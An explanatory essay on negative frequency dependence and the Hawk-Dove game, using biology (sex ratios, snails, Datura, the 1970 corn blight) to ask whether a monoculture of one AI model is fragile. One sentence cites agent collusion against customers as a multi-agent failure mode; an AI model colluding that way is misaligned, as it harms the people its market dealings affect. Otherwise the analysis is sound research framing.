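# Negative frequency dependence among deployed AI agents, and whether a monoculture of one model is fragile

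## Frequency dependence and the Hawk-Dove game

Negative frequency dependence means that a type does worse, compared with its rivals, the more common it becomes. Biologists use it to explain why many populations keep several types instead of the best one replacing the rest. The sex ratio is the classic case. In 1930, R. A. Fisher asked why about half of all mammals are male, even in species where most males never mate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, his answer was that the rarer sex has the advantage. When females outnumber males, the average male leaves more grandchildren than the average female, so selection favors parents who produce more sons, and the number of males rises until females no longer outnumber them.

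The same reasoning might apply to AI agents, meaning programs built on language models that buy, negotiate or write code on a user's behalf. If a way of acting earns less as more agents adopt it, rival ways of acting could survive without anyone planning for them. If it doesn't, one model could end up nearly everywhere, which raises the question of whether a population without rivals is in danger. Whether a mixed population is better off than a uniform one is a separate question. In the Hawk-Dove game, a small model from biology, the two questions have different answers, though people often treat them as one. Anyone can check the arithmetic by hand.

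### Terms

A type is a group of agents that count as the same for the purpose at hand. It may be one model, one training recipe (the data, methods and source models from which developers make a model), or one strategy (a rule for what to do in each situation). Several models can come from one recipe. Two agents can belong to the same type in one sense and to different types in another, since copies of one model with different instructions may well play different strategies. A type's share is the fraction of the population that belongs to it. Biologists call this fraction "frequency", which is where the term "frequency dependence" comes from. A payoff is what an agent earns for its user in an interaction.

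Frequency dependence is negative when a type's payoff relative to other types falls as its share rises, and positive when that relative payoff rises. If a shared server slows down and every agent loses equally, all payoffs fall but relative payoffs don't change. Knight, Palmer-Liyu and Hutton (2026), in *Discrete Event Population Updates*, give an example of negative frequency dependence in which students look for seats in a library with several floors. If most of them start at the top and work down, a student who starts at the bottom will probably find a seat sooner, but that advantage shrinks as more students do the same.

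A type invades when it grows from a very small share of a population made up of another type. In a stable mix, all the types present earn the same, and the population returns to the same shares after a small disturbance. A monoculture is a population made up mostly of one type, or of several types with nearly the same weaknesses, since different models can be closely related. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models with overlapping training data, and they warn of shared failure modes, security holes and biases.

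Exploitability and fragility are different. A type is exploitable if an opponent or newcomer can gain by playing against its known behaviour. For example, if a negotiating agent always accepts the third offer, an opponent who has noticed the habit can make two bad offers and then a third that is barely better. A population is fragile if one cause can bring a large loss to many of its members at once. Suppose each of a thousand agents fails on one day a year. If the failures are scattered, about three agents are down on any given day. If all thousand fail on the same day, the average loss per agent is the same, but the population is fragile. The negotiating agents can be exploitable without being fragile, because they lose a little at a time to opponents who have noticed their habit. A population can also be fragile without being exploitable, when the common cause is an accident from which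 nobody gains.

### When a payoff counts as fitness

In biology the payoff is a contribution to reproductive success, so a type with a higher payoff leaves more copies by definition. AI agents don't reproduce, and their shares change when users switch agents, when developers retire a model or build on it, and sometimes when a regulator bans one. Hammond and colleagues compare these choices to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces, and the training of an individual model to the development of a single organism. They also distinguish selection from competition. Two agents may compete hard for the same customers, but there is no selection unless someone changes something in response to the result.

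The same report proposes using evolutionary game theory to study AI agents, and mentions frequency-dependent selection in particular because it has helped explain animal conflict, human cooperation, honest signalling and social norms. Hammond and colleagues leave it to future work to establish which concepts carry over to artificial agents and which need changing. They regard the intensity of selection as crucial for prediction. This covers both how quickly agents take up the successful behaviour of their peers and how quickly users adopt or discard agents.

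For deployed agents, then, payoff counts as fitness only if higher payoffs make the type spread, and for that users or developers have to find out which agents earn more and copy them. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, build this condition into a simulation. Each of 512 simulated users runs an assistant with a particular model and a particular attitude, selfish or collective. After each round of games every user looks at one random peer and takes over the peer's model and attitude with probability

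1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the peer's payoff minus the user's own and β sets the intensity of selection. With β at 1 and payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, as in their main runs, the pull is mild. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and a peer with the largest possible lead about 73 per cent of the time. In groups of 64 even this mild pull led to populations of mostly selfish assistants and low earnings all round. Willis and colleagues say plainly that their model omits brand loyalty, switching costs and every preference that has nothing to do with payoff. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, assume a similar copying rule when they use measured payoffs to work out which of five production models would spread.

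It is hard to say how far real users meet the condition. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 82.4 per cent of the 170 active chat assistant users surveyed had used two or more models, which suggests that switching is easy. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, found that no single model dominates, but also that switching can become difficult for technical reasons and because of habit. Neither study measures whether people move towards the agent that earned more, which is what matters most here. People who use several assistants may be choosing among them by price or tone.

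Claims about how shares change over time, including every claim about invasion and stability, depend on this condition. Claims about what agents earn at a given mix would hold even if nobody ever switched.

### From snakes and deer to a two-by-two table

The Hawk-Dove game comes from the puzzle of why animals hold back when they fight. Male snakes of many species wrestle one another without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but don't attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. The accepted explanation had been that restraint is good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, used game theory to ask whether restraint could benefit the individual animal. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, later described the change from the classical theory as "natural selection replaces reason". Classical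 game theory assumed that players work out their best move, but in the biological version strategies with higher payoffs become more common without any reasoning. The theory can therefore be used for software too, since a user can copy a successful agent without knowing why it succeeds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*, Maynard Smith credited the original idea to Price, whose unpublished manuscript on fighting had prompted his own work.

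In their 1973 paper, Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests between five strategies on a computer. "Hawk" always fights dangerously. "Mouse" never does, and runs from any opponent that does. "Retaliator" fights conventionally unless the opponent escalates, "Prober-Retaliator" does the same but occasionally escalates unprovoked, and "Bully" escalates but gives way to an opponent that fights back. A win added 60 points to a player's score, and a serious injury subtracted 100. They ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen pairings and put the average payoffs in a table, with a row for each player's strategy and a column for each opponent's.

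Their invasion test compares the payoffs in one column. When nearly everyone in the population is a Hawk, only the payoffs against Hawk matter. Hawk averages −19.5 against Hawk, Bully 4.9 and Mouse 19.5, so Bully and Mouse can both invade. In a population of Mice, a Mouse averages 29 and a Hawk 80, so Hawks can invade.

Retaliator passes the test, or nearly. Against Retaliators no strategy earns more than Retaliator's own 29, though Mouse earns 29 too. The tie is less innocent than it looks. Nothing in a Retaliator population pushes Mice out, so their number can drift upwards by chance, and Prober-Retaliators do very well against Mice. If a fraction m of the population are Mice and the rest Retaliators, a Retaliator still earns 29, while a Prober-Retaliator earns 26.9 + 29.8m, which is the larger number once m exceeds 7 per cent. An apparently safe population can become open to one newcomer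 because another, harmless one has spread first. (By the formal definition of stability later in the same paper, a tie is good enough only if the resident strategy does better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself. Retaliator and Mouse tie on that as well.)

Textbooks have since reduced the game to two strategies and two numbers. Two individuals meet over a prize worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which reduces its payoff by C. A Dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the assumptions: two Hawks always fight, and each is equally likely to be injured; a Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole prize; and two Doves share it. The row player's average payoffs are as follows.

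| | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

For animals, V and C are changes in reproductive success, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that V needs a different interpretation in cultural applications. Krivan and Cressman (2022) add that biologists often struggle to measure gains and losses in one currency, whereas economists can use money. Agents that trade or bargain for paying users may therefore be easier to study than animals. V could be a contract, a discount or a slot on a busy server, and C could be the loss of a deal that collapses when two aggressive agents meet, or the fees for a bidding war between them.

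### The stable share of Hawks

Let x be the share of Hawks, and let agents meet at random in a large population. A Hawk then meets another Hawk with probability x and a Dove with probability 1 − x, and the same goes for a Dove. Their average payoffs are

Hawk: x(V − C)/2 + (1 − x)V

Dove: (1 − x)V/2

and the Hawk's lead over the Dove is the difference between the two lines,

lead = (V − Cx)/2.

Hawks' payoff advantage over Doves falls linearly as Hawks become more common, which is the simplest form of negative frequency dependence. The prize V sets the size of the advantage when Hawks are very rare, and the injury cost C alone sets how steeply it falls.

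To get from payoffs to changing shares one needs a rule of growth. The standard one is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker proposed in 1978. Under it, a type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. In a population of two types, the Hawks' payoff minus the average equals (1 − x) times their lead over Doves, so

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(V − Cx)/2.

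The share stops changing at x = 0, x = 1 and x = V/C. *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (Chen, Yi and Ma, 2026) gives the same derivation, with b and c for V and C. It confirms that when the loss from injury exceeds the value of the prize (C > V), x = 0 and x = 1 are unstable and every mixed population moves towards V/C.

The replicator equation is an idealisation, but copying among users gives much the same result. Under the rule in the simulation by Willis and colleagues, Dove users look at Hawk users as often as the reverse, in proportion to x(1 − x), and users copy the higher earner more often than the lower. In a large population the net flow towards Hawk is x(1 − x) × tanh(β × lead / 2). Because tanh has the same sign as its argument, the Hawk share rises and falls under the same conditions as in the replicator equation and comes to rest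 at the same points, though it moves at a different speed.

The invasion test gives the same result with less algebra. A lone Hawk among Doves earns V while the Doves earn V/2, so Hawks can always invade. A lone Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the Hawks earn (V − C)/2, which is negative if C is larger than V, so in that case Doves can invade too. Each type then does better than the other when it is rare, so neither can eliminate the other.

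With V = 4 and C = 10, a Hawk gets −3 against a Hawk and 4 against a Dove, while a Dove gets 0 against a Hawk and 2 against a Dove. If a share x of the population plays Hawk, Hawks average 4 − 7x and Doves average 2 − 2x. The difference, 2 − 5x, is zero at x = 0.4, which is V/C.

| Hawk share x | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all Doves) | 4 for a lone newcomer | 2 | 2 |
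| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.95 |
| 0.4 (stable mix) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | −0.9 | 0.6 | −0.45 |
| 1 (all Hawks) | −3 | 0 for a lone newcomer | −3 |

If the Hawk share rises to 0.5, Hawks earn half a point less than Doves and their share shrinks. If it falls to 0.3, Hawks earn half a point more and their share grows. Identical agents that each play Hawk at random 40 per cent of the time, which biologists call a mixed strategy, also produce the same 0.4 proportion of Hawk play. A stable proportion of aggressive behaviour therefore does not necessarily mean that the agents differ.

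The average payoff in the last column is 2 − 5x². Somebody wins the prize in every encounter, so the average agent gets half of it, 2 points, whatever the mix. The only loss comes from injuries when two Hawks meet, which happens in a fraction x² of encounters and takes an average of 5 points from each of them. Any rise in the Hawk share, even from zero, therefore lowers the average payoff.

### Open to invasion and still better off

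A population of Doves is the best-off in the table, but it is exploitable, since the first Hawk earns 4 where the residents earn 2. Once the Hawks stop spreading, they and the remaining Doves each earn 1.2. The population is then diverse and stable, but its average payoff has dropped by 40 per cent.

The same mix is an improvement if the population starts as all Hawks, who earn −3 each. Doves invade, and the average payoff rises to 1.2. Whether variety helps therefore depends on which uniform population the mix is compared with. Showing that a newcomer can invade a population of AI agents, or that a mixture of agents is stable, doesn't show whether users would be better off with the mixture.

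*How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* (Svensson and Connallon, 2018) reviews theory going back to the 1940s in which mixtures can do better or worse than a single type, so we can't assume they are usually worse. In one of its examples, a first type's fitness falls as it spreads while a second type's fitness stays constant. As an illustration, suppose the first type earns 10 − 5p at share p and the second always earns 8. The stable mix is at p = 0.4, where both earn 8, the same as a population of the second type alone. The average is highest at p = 0.2, where it is 8.2. Some variety therefore raises the average in this case, but selection keeps increasing the first type's share past the best level until the benefit is gone.

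In another of their examples, two types compete for resources. If the types need entirely different resources, the environment can support a mixed population twice as large as a uniform one. The gain shrinks as their needs overlap. Hawk and Dove fight over a single prize, so mixing them can't produce this kind of gain. Mixing agents that serve different customers, or search for bargains in different places, might produce a large one.

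The average also counts only what the agents earn for their own users, not the effects on other people. Two Doves that share a market peacefully may do so at a customer's expense. Hammond and colleagues list collusion, where agents cooperate in settings such as markets where we would rather they competed, as one of the three main ways multi-agent systems fail.

The payoff table does not measure fragility in the sense of many agents failing at once. Each entry is an average over many contests, and the average is the same whether losses occur one at a time or together. The values of V and C therefore can't determine whether an all-Dove population is fragile or robust. That requires evidence about what the agents have in common.

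The derivation makes two further assumptions that deployed agents may not satisfy. The first is that the population is so large that chance has no effect. Theorists often model finite populations with the Moran process. As Knight and colleagues describe it, each step copies one individual, chosen with a probability proportional to its fitness, and puts the copy in place of another chosen at random. The steps repeat until only one type remains. A newcomer with a real advantage can still disappear in the first few steps by chance. The second assumption is that individuals meet at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations by Martin Nowak and Robert May in which players on a grid meet only their neighbours, and cooperators sometimes persist in a game where random meetings would have wiped them out. Agents that deal mostly with a fixed circle of partners may be closer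 to the grid than to random meetings.

### When rivals do not survive

In Hawk-Dove, each type can invade the other. With two types, the invasion test has two other possible outcomes, and in both only one type survives.

In a coordination game, neither type can invade a population of the other. Suppose agents can close deals in either of two message formats. Two agents earn 3 each if both use format A, 2 each if both use format B, and nothing if their formats differ. When a share x of agents use A, its lead over B is 5x − 2, which is the Hawk's lead from the worked example with the sign reversed. A therefore dies out if x starts below 0.4 and takes over if x starts above it. At exactly 0.4, the average payoff is 1.2, the lowest of any mix. Each format does better as it becomes more common, so frequency dependence is positive and mixed populations don't last. The population can also get stuck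 on B, because its users will not switch one at a time even though everyone would earn more with A.

In a dominance game, only one of the two types can invade the other. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual example. Two cooperators might earn 3 each and two defectors 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defectors earn more than cooperators whatever their share of the population, so cooperators die out and the average payoff drops from 3 to 1. *The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness* cites a case in a virus that infects bacteria, where a "defecting" strain outcompetes the other inside shared host cells and lowers average fitness. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), one of three types of agent built on the language model Kimi-K2 increased its share from nearly every starting mix in the Coin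 Game.

The Prisoner's Dilemma also shows that negative frequency dependence alone is not enough to keep rivals alive. With the payoffs above, the defector's lead over the cooperator shrinks from 2 points when defectors are rare to 1 point when they are nearly everywhere. This decline meets the definition, but the lead never reaches zero. The same happens in Hawk-Dove if the prize is large enough. If V rises from 4 to 12 and C stays at 10, the Hawk's lead becomes 6 − 5x. It falls as steeply as before, but it is still 1 in a population of nothing but Hawks, so the Doves disappear. A popular AI agent could likewise lose some of its edge as more people use it and still displace its rivals. For rivals to persist, the edge has to become a disadvantage before the agent's share reaches 100 per cent.

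With three types, the shares may never settle. Chen and colleagues note that the replicator equation has 49 possible patterns for three types, compared with four for two (counting dominance twice, once for each winner), and that nobody has yet classified the patterns for more than three. The best-known pattern is rock-paper-scissors, in which each type beats one rival and loses to the other. Suppose a win adds a to a type's payoff, a loss subtracts 1 and a tie adds nothing. If a is greater than 1, the shares spiral inwards until each type holds a third. If a equals 1, they cycle forever. If a is less than 1, the swings widen and each type in turn comes close to vanishing, when chance could eliminate it in a finite population. This variety also depends on all three types being present. If scissors disappears, perhaps because a developer has retired the model that played it, paper beats rock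 at every share and the population ends up all paper.

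## What biology shows about rare types and uniform populations

The Hawk-Dove game shows that rare types can have an advantage, but not how often they do. Biologists have looked for such advantages in wild populations, testing whether the rarer type within a population does better than the more common one. They have also compared whole populations and gathered a lot of evidence that genetically uniform ones suffer more disease. This is a separate effect, since a farmer who sows two wheat varieties together may see less disease even if neither variety gains anything from being rare.

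### Where rarity pays

Fisher's sex ratio is the clearest case of an advantage to being rare, because the advantage follows from arithmetic. All offspring have one father and one mother, so if 50 males and 100 females produce 300 offspring, the average male has six and the average female has three. Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026), in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, call this "basic rarity" because the advantage depends only on which sex is scarcer. Similarly, in plants that avoid inbreeding, pollen that carries a rare version of the genes involved is more likely to find a receptive mate, and these species have a very large number of versions. Brisson (2018), in *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding*, credits this case to the geneticist Sewall Wright.

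In the grove snail, *Cepaea nemoralis*, the rare type's advantage comes from a predator. The snails' shells differ in colour and pattern, and song thrushes form a search image, a habit of looking for the kind of prey they have met most often. Suppose a thrush eats ten snails from a group of 90 yellow and 10 pink ones. If it ate nine yellow and one pink, every snail would run the same risk and neither colour would gain. A thrush with a search image for yellow might eat ten yellow snails and no pink ones. Pink then spreads until it is the common colour, the thrushes switch to pink, and yellow has the advantage. Brisson treats the snails as a classic example, but Falk and colleagues mention rarity as one of several suggested causes of the variation. Surmacki, Ożarowska-Nowicka and Rosin (2013), in *Color polymorphism in a land snail Cepaea nemoralis*, call bird predation one of the most probable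 causes, but point out that all earlier studies had judged how conspicuous the shells were by human eyesight, which differs from a bird's.

A type's success can depend on how common it is relative to another species. Harmless animals that look like poisonous ones do well while they are few compared with the poisonous ones. In a classic experiment that Falk and colleagues describe, starlings chose among mealworms, some of which had been dipped in bitter quinine. Nearly all the harmless lookalikes survived when they were few, and a smaller share survived as their proportion rose. Anyone who claims that an AI agent benefits from being rare would likewise have to specify whether it is rare among all agents or only among those that a particular opponent has learned to recognise.

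### Sticky and velvety plants

*Datura wrightii* is a desert shrub whose adult plants have either sticky or velvety hairs, depending on a single gene. In the late 1990s, the ecologists Hare and Elle recorded the share of each type in more than 50 populations. They also found that velvety plants produced more seed, so one would expect the sticky type to disappear. Goldberg, Lively and colleagues revisited 37 of these populations between 2016 and 2018 and classified every plant they found by sight and touch (*Herbivore‐mediated negative frequency‐dependent selection underlies a trichome dimorphism in nature*, 2020).

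Both types were still present in 34 of the 37 populations. One of the other three had been entirely velvety from the start. The remaining two had each lost a different type, but they had also shrunk, from 53 plants to 12 and from 192 to 3. Across all the populations, the sticky share tended to fall where it had been high and rise where it had been low. On average, a starting share ten percentage points higher went with a change 2.3 points lower. The relationship is loose, since the starting share accounts for only 13 per cent of the variation in these changes.

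Goldberg and colleagues then tried to explain the pattern without any advantage for rarity. Chance alone should have eliminated a type from more populations. Simulations of chance averaged 6.5 such losses, and only 0.1 per cent of the 10,000 runs had two or fewer. If one type had been better everywhere, its average share should have risen, but it didn't. Migration between populations should have made them more alike, but they varied about as much as before, and neighbours were no more similar than distant populations. Measurement errors can also create the appearance of a return to the middle, because a share that is overestimated in the first survey will seem to have fallen by the second. Simulated errors did produce a negative slope, but never one as steep as in the field.

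Plant-eating insects provide a plausible mechanism. A sap-sucking bug that specialises on sticky plants did the most damage where sticky plants were common, and a leaf beetle did the most damage where velvety plants were common, so each type seems to suffer more from one of its enemies as it spreads. The evidence for this mechanism is less consistent. In nine populations surveyed in 2016, the sticky share had fallen most where the bug was most numerous, but the larger 2017 survey found no link between insects or their damage and the change since the 1990s. Goldberg and colleagues observed the plants without altering the share of each type, and they acknowledge that only experiments could show conclusively what drives the selection.

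### Advantages that only look like rarity

Brisson accepts that negative frequency dependence maintains variety in many species, but he argues that biologists often mistake other processes for it. He describes several ways this happens.

A rare type may succeed because it is new, not because it is rare. In 1949 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested that an animal with a rare defence against disease has an advantage, because the parasites have adapted to the defences of the majority. Brisson replies that if a huge number of animals with the new defence arrived at once, making it common from the first day, they would resist the parasites just as well. They benefit because the parasites haven't adapted to them yet, and in most cases new defences will replace old ones without any lasting mix. Brisson makes the same point about influenza. A new strain spreads fast because few people are immune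 to it, and it spreads equally fast whether it makes up one flu infection in a million or all of them.

A common type may also do badly because its absolute numbers are too high. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that a type that is "its own worst enemy" will lose fitness as it becomes more common. But a population with only one type also grows more slowly as its rising numbers crowd its habitat, even though that type's share stays at 100 per cent.

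Finally, two types may coexist because each is better in its own niche. Brisson imagines a habitat in which type A does best in a small niche with room for ten individuals, and type B does best in a niche with room for thousands. If there are 10 of A and 90 of B, A has no room to grow while B multiplies rapidly. The more common type has the advantage, yet both persist. He thinks separate niches explain the variety in a surface protein of the bacterium that causes Lyme disease. Most host animals carry only some of the common variants, and hosts of the same species tend to carry the same ones, as they would if each host species were a set of niches. Another geneticist, Bryan Clarke, had argued that separate niches are one way frequency dependence arises, but Brisson's example shows that they don't always produce it.

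The three explanations can look identical to an observer who records only which types are present, so Brisson proposes experiments to distinguish them from a true advantage of rarity.

| Experiment | If rarity pays | If something else is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Change the shares by hand | The type does relatively better where it is rarer | A new type does equally well at any share |
| Bring back a type that was once common and has died out | It spreads, because it is rare again | It fails, because its enemies have already adapted to it |
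| Raise the carrying capacity, for example with extra food | The relative success of common and rare types stays the same | The common type catches up, because crowding had held it back |

The second experiment gives a clear answer only while the old enemies are still present and can beat the old type. If they lose that ability as they adapt to new types, the old type can return, and rarity does matter in the long run. Moving types between habitats is the direct way to test for niches. Researchers did this with acorn barnacles that carry different versions of an enzyme, and confirmed that each version suited a different part of the shore.

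By this standard, the Datura record is suggestive but incomplete. Goldberg and colleagues ruled out several alternatives, but not niches, and they also found that the sticky type had increased more in drier places.

The same confusions could easily arise with AI agents. A new bargaining agent may do well because its opponents haven't learned its habits, and it would do just as well in its first week if half of all users adopted it on the same day. A popular booking agent may do badly because its users all want the same few restaurant tables, in which case adding tables would solve the problem without changing the agent's market share. A coding model can coexist with a customer-service model because the two do different jobs. A claim of negative frequency dependence among agents should have to pass Brisson's tests, which are probably easier to run on software than on snails. An experimenter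 can set the shares in a simulated market, and can bring back a retired model if its developer has kept it.

### Disease in uniform populations

Many parasites can infect only hosts with certain genes. If every plant in a field is genetically identical, a fungus that can infect one can infect them all, whereas in a mixed field many of its spores land on plants that resist it. *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) combined 102 studies of this effect, with 2,004 measurements on 81 host-parasite pairings.

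In most of the studies, researchers set up populations with more or less genetic variety, exposed them to parasites and compared the results. Variety reduced parasitism by about 18 per cent in hosts other than crops. In crops, it reduced parasitism by 57 per cent in the eight studies that Gibson and Nguyen could analyse in the same way, and by roughly half in a cruder analysis of all 55 crop studies.

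Gibson and Nguyen think the crop figure is a best case. In 54 of the 55 crop studies, the researchers already knew which varieties resisted the disease, so they could combine plants that differed in resistance. In 22 of the 25 experiments on other hosts, researchers mixed genotypes without knowing which were resistant. Crop mixtures with unequal shares of each variety worked better than equal mixtures, and more than half of the unequal ones were weighted towards resistant varieties. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having more resistant plants rather than from diversity itself. Mixing AI models without knowing whether they have different weaknesses is more like the experiments on other hosts, where the effect was smaller.

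Less disease also doesn't translate directly into a larger harvest. In one well-known trial, mixing rice varieties halved the damage from a fungus called rice blast and doubled the yield of a desirable variety. But earlier meta-analyses cited by Gibson and Nguyen found that crop mixtures raised yields by only 2 to 4 per cent on average, with larger gains where parasites were common.

The protective effect of diversity does not appear on average in natural populations. Across 22 observational studies, the correlation between genetic diversity and parasitism was −0.03, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.21 to 0.15. Some studies found strong negative correlations and others strong positive ones, possibly because diversity and parasitism affect each other. On islands, where a few founders may determine diversity, more diverse populations had fewer parasites. Where hosts evolve in response to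 their parasites, heavy parasitism can favour rare lineages and so increase diversity, which may make the most parasitised populations the most diverse. Two of the strongest positive correlations came from freshwater snails and the worms that infect them, and there is independent evidence of selection against common types in these snails. A survey of companies that use AI agents could mislead in the same way. If companies diversify after an attack, those with the most varied agents might have the worst record of attacks.

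### Specialised parasites and the size of outbreaks

These averages leave out the large simultaneous losses that make a population fragile. If one strain of parasite can infect half of all host genotypes, about half of the populations with a single genotype will be completely open to infection and the rest will be safe. In each mixed population, about half of the members will be susceptible. If we ignore how the disease spreads from host to host, the average loss is the same for both kinds of population, but each uniform population suffers either disaster or no loss. When there are many strains, disaster becomes predictable because every uniform population will probably encounter one that can infect all its members.

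Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, tested such ideas on 211 effect sizes from 48 studies of animals and bacteria. Much of the data came from two earlier meta-analyses, one of them Gibson and Nguyen's, so his results don't independently confirm theirs. On average, parasites did worse in more diverse host populations by 0.29 of a standard deviation (95 per cent interval 0.02 to 0.57). He detected no effect of diversity on how much parasite success varied between populations. That estimate was close to zero, but its interval runs from about a quarter less relative variation to about two-fifths more, so he could have missed an effect large enough to matter in practice.

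The protective effect was statistically detectable only for parasites with a single host species, where the reductions were 0.54 and 0.76 of a standard deviation, depending on whether the parasites themselves were genetically uniform or diverse. For parasites with several host species, the estimates were 0.42 and 0.23, and neither differed clearly from zero.

A rough calculation shows why a parasite's specialisation should matter. Suppose that in a uniform field each infected plant infects three others. If only a share *p* of the plants can catch the disease, and they are randomly mixed with the rest, each infected plant infects 3*p* others, and the outbreak dies out once *p* is below a third. If the parasite can infect every variety, each infected plant still infects three others, however many varieties the farmer sows. Variety therefore protects only against threats that some of the types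 can withstand. For AI agents, that protection depends on how often an attack on one model also works on another.

The logic is sound, but Paplauskas's evidence for it is weaker than his main result suggests. He couldn't measure how closely a parasite depends on particular genes within a host species, so he used the number of host species instead. A single study of bacteria supplied 49 of the 68 effect sizes for genetically uniform specialist parasites. Nearly all the data on uniform parasites came from laboratories and most of the data on diverse ones came from the field, so the effect of parasite diversity is hard to separate from the effect of the setting. Gibson and Nguyen had also found no consistent effect of the parasite's host range in their experiments on animals, bacteria and wild plants.

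### The corn blight of 1970

The epidemic of southern corn leaf blight in the United States shows how a specialised parasite can exploit a weakness that many varieties share. To produce hybrid corn, seed companies had to remove the pollen-shedding tassels from one of the two parent lines. In the 1960s they avoided this work by using plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which don't produce fertile pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of the cell outside the nucleus, and plants inherit its genes from the mother. By 1970, an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of the country's corn had the Texas type, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*.

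Farmers were still growing many different corn hybrids. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* recounts that in the spring of 1970 the plant pathologist Art Hooker warned that this diversity was deceptive, because the hybrids came from many inbred lines but had essentially uniform cytoplasm. Counting the hybrids would not have revealed the monoculture, and counting AI models could fail in the same way if they all came from one training recipe.

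The blight was an old, minor disease. *Odyssey of environmental and microbial interventions in maize crop improvement* reports that its most widespread form, race O, infects corn with any kind of cytoplasm. A new form, race T, caused the epidemic. It produces a toxin and attacks only corn with the Texas cytoplasm, according to PlantwisePlus Knowledge Bank's *Cochliobolus heterostrophus (southern leaf spot)*. Race T spread through the southeastern states from late February and had reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August. Some fields were nearly a total loss. The national harvest fell about 700 million bushels, or roughly 15 per cent, short of a forecast of 4.8 billion, though drought caused part of the shortfall.

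The loss was much smaller than the vulnerable share of the crop. According to Bauer, an epidemic needs a susceptible host, a virulent parasite and suitable weather. A shared weakness therefore makes an epidemic possible but not inevitable. Dry weather held the disease back in the western Corn Belt in 1970. The following year the fungus was present earlier and much of the crop was still susceptible, but cool, dry weather in July and August kept the damage down, and the country had record corn yields. Farmers had also planted more resistant seed than expected.

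People still disagree about whether the seed industry should have known better. Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, reject the textbook account that breeders blundered, and describe the epidemic as an unlucky result of a technology meant to make seed production more efficient. But there had been warnings. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, reports that the new race was discovered in the Philippines in 1961. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025), the plant pathologist Gayle Worf recalls investigating a different disease, yellow leaf blight, in the late 1960s. He and a colleague planted inbred lines that differed genetically only in their cytoplasm, and only those with the Texas type were susceptible. When he suggested to seed producers in 1968 that they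 return to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites, a leading distributor of inbred seed angrily rebuked him.

So two different fungi exploited the same weakness within a few years. In *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018) found the genes for race T's toxin in ancestral species of fungus, which suggests that the genes are far older than the corn they helped to destroy. The ability to exploit the Texas cytoplasm may have existed long before seed companies used it in most of a continent's corn.

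The epidemic is good evidence that a shared weakness can cause a large simultaneous loss, but much weaker evidence that being rare is itself an advantage. Corn with normal cytoplasm was rare in 1970 and did better than the rest, but Worf had already found in inbred lines that this cytoplasm protected plants from the related disease. It would have resisted race T however common it was. The share of Texas corn still mattered, because it determined how much susceptible corn the fungus could spread through.

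## Whether copies of one model can supply the variety themselves

Copies of an AI model are less rigid than the plants in a field of Texas corn, which could not change the weakness they shared. Two copies may behave differently because they have different instructions from users or different histories, or because a language model picks each word partly at random. If copies can produce a mix of behaviour by themselves, negative frequency dependence could keep behaviour varied even if every rival model disappeared.

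### Two ways to get 40 per cent Hawk play

In the worked Hawk-Dove example, with a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, the stable 40 per cent of Hawk play can come from a population of Hawks and Doves or from identical agents that each play Hawk 40 per cent of the time. If agents meet at random, both agents play Hawk in 16 per cent of encounters and the average payoff is 1.2 in both cases. Any blend of Hawks, Doves and randomisers works equally well if Hawk play adds up to 40 per cent, because all three then earn the same average payoff.

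The replicator equation does not determine which blend a population ends up with, so the outcome depends on chance. Biologists used to argue, with good reason, that chance would favour the randomisers. Suppose chance pushes the proportion of Hawk play from V/C to some other value q. An agent that keeps playing Hawk with probability V/C then earns C(V/C − q)²/2 more than the population's average. This is positive whether q is above or below V/C, because the difference is squared. With q at 0.5 in the worked example, the advantage is 0.05 points. Small disturbances never stop in a finite population, and each one helps a little, so biologists concluded that the randomisers would almost certainly take over a large population.

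Simulations gave a different answer, and Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, worked out why. They analysed a large but finite population of Hawks, Doves and randomisers in which C is twice V, so that Hawk play settles at one half. If Hawks and Doves each start with a share y, the randomisers take over with probability

1 − G(y)/G(½), where G(z) = 1 − (1 + z)e^(−z).

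If Hawks, Doves and randomisers each start as a third of the population, the randomisers have a 51 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 33 per cent by luck alone. The formula doesn't include population size, so a larger population doesn't raise that chance. In the remaining cases, the randomisers die out and leave equal numbers of Hawks and Doves.

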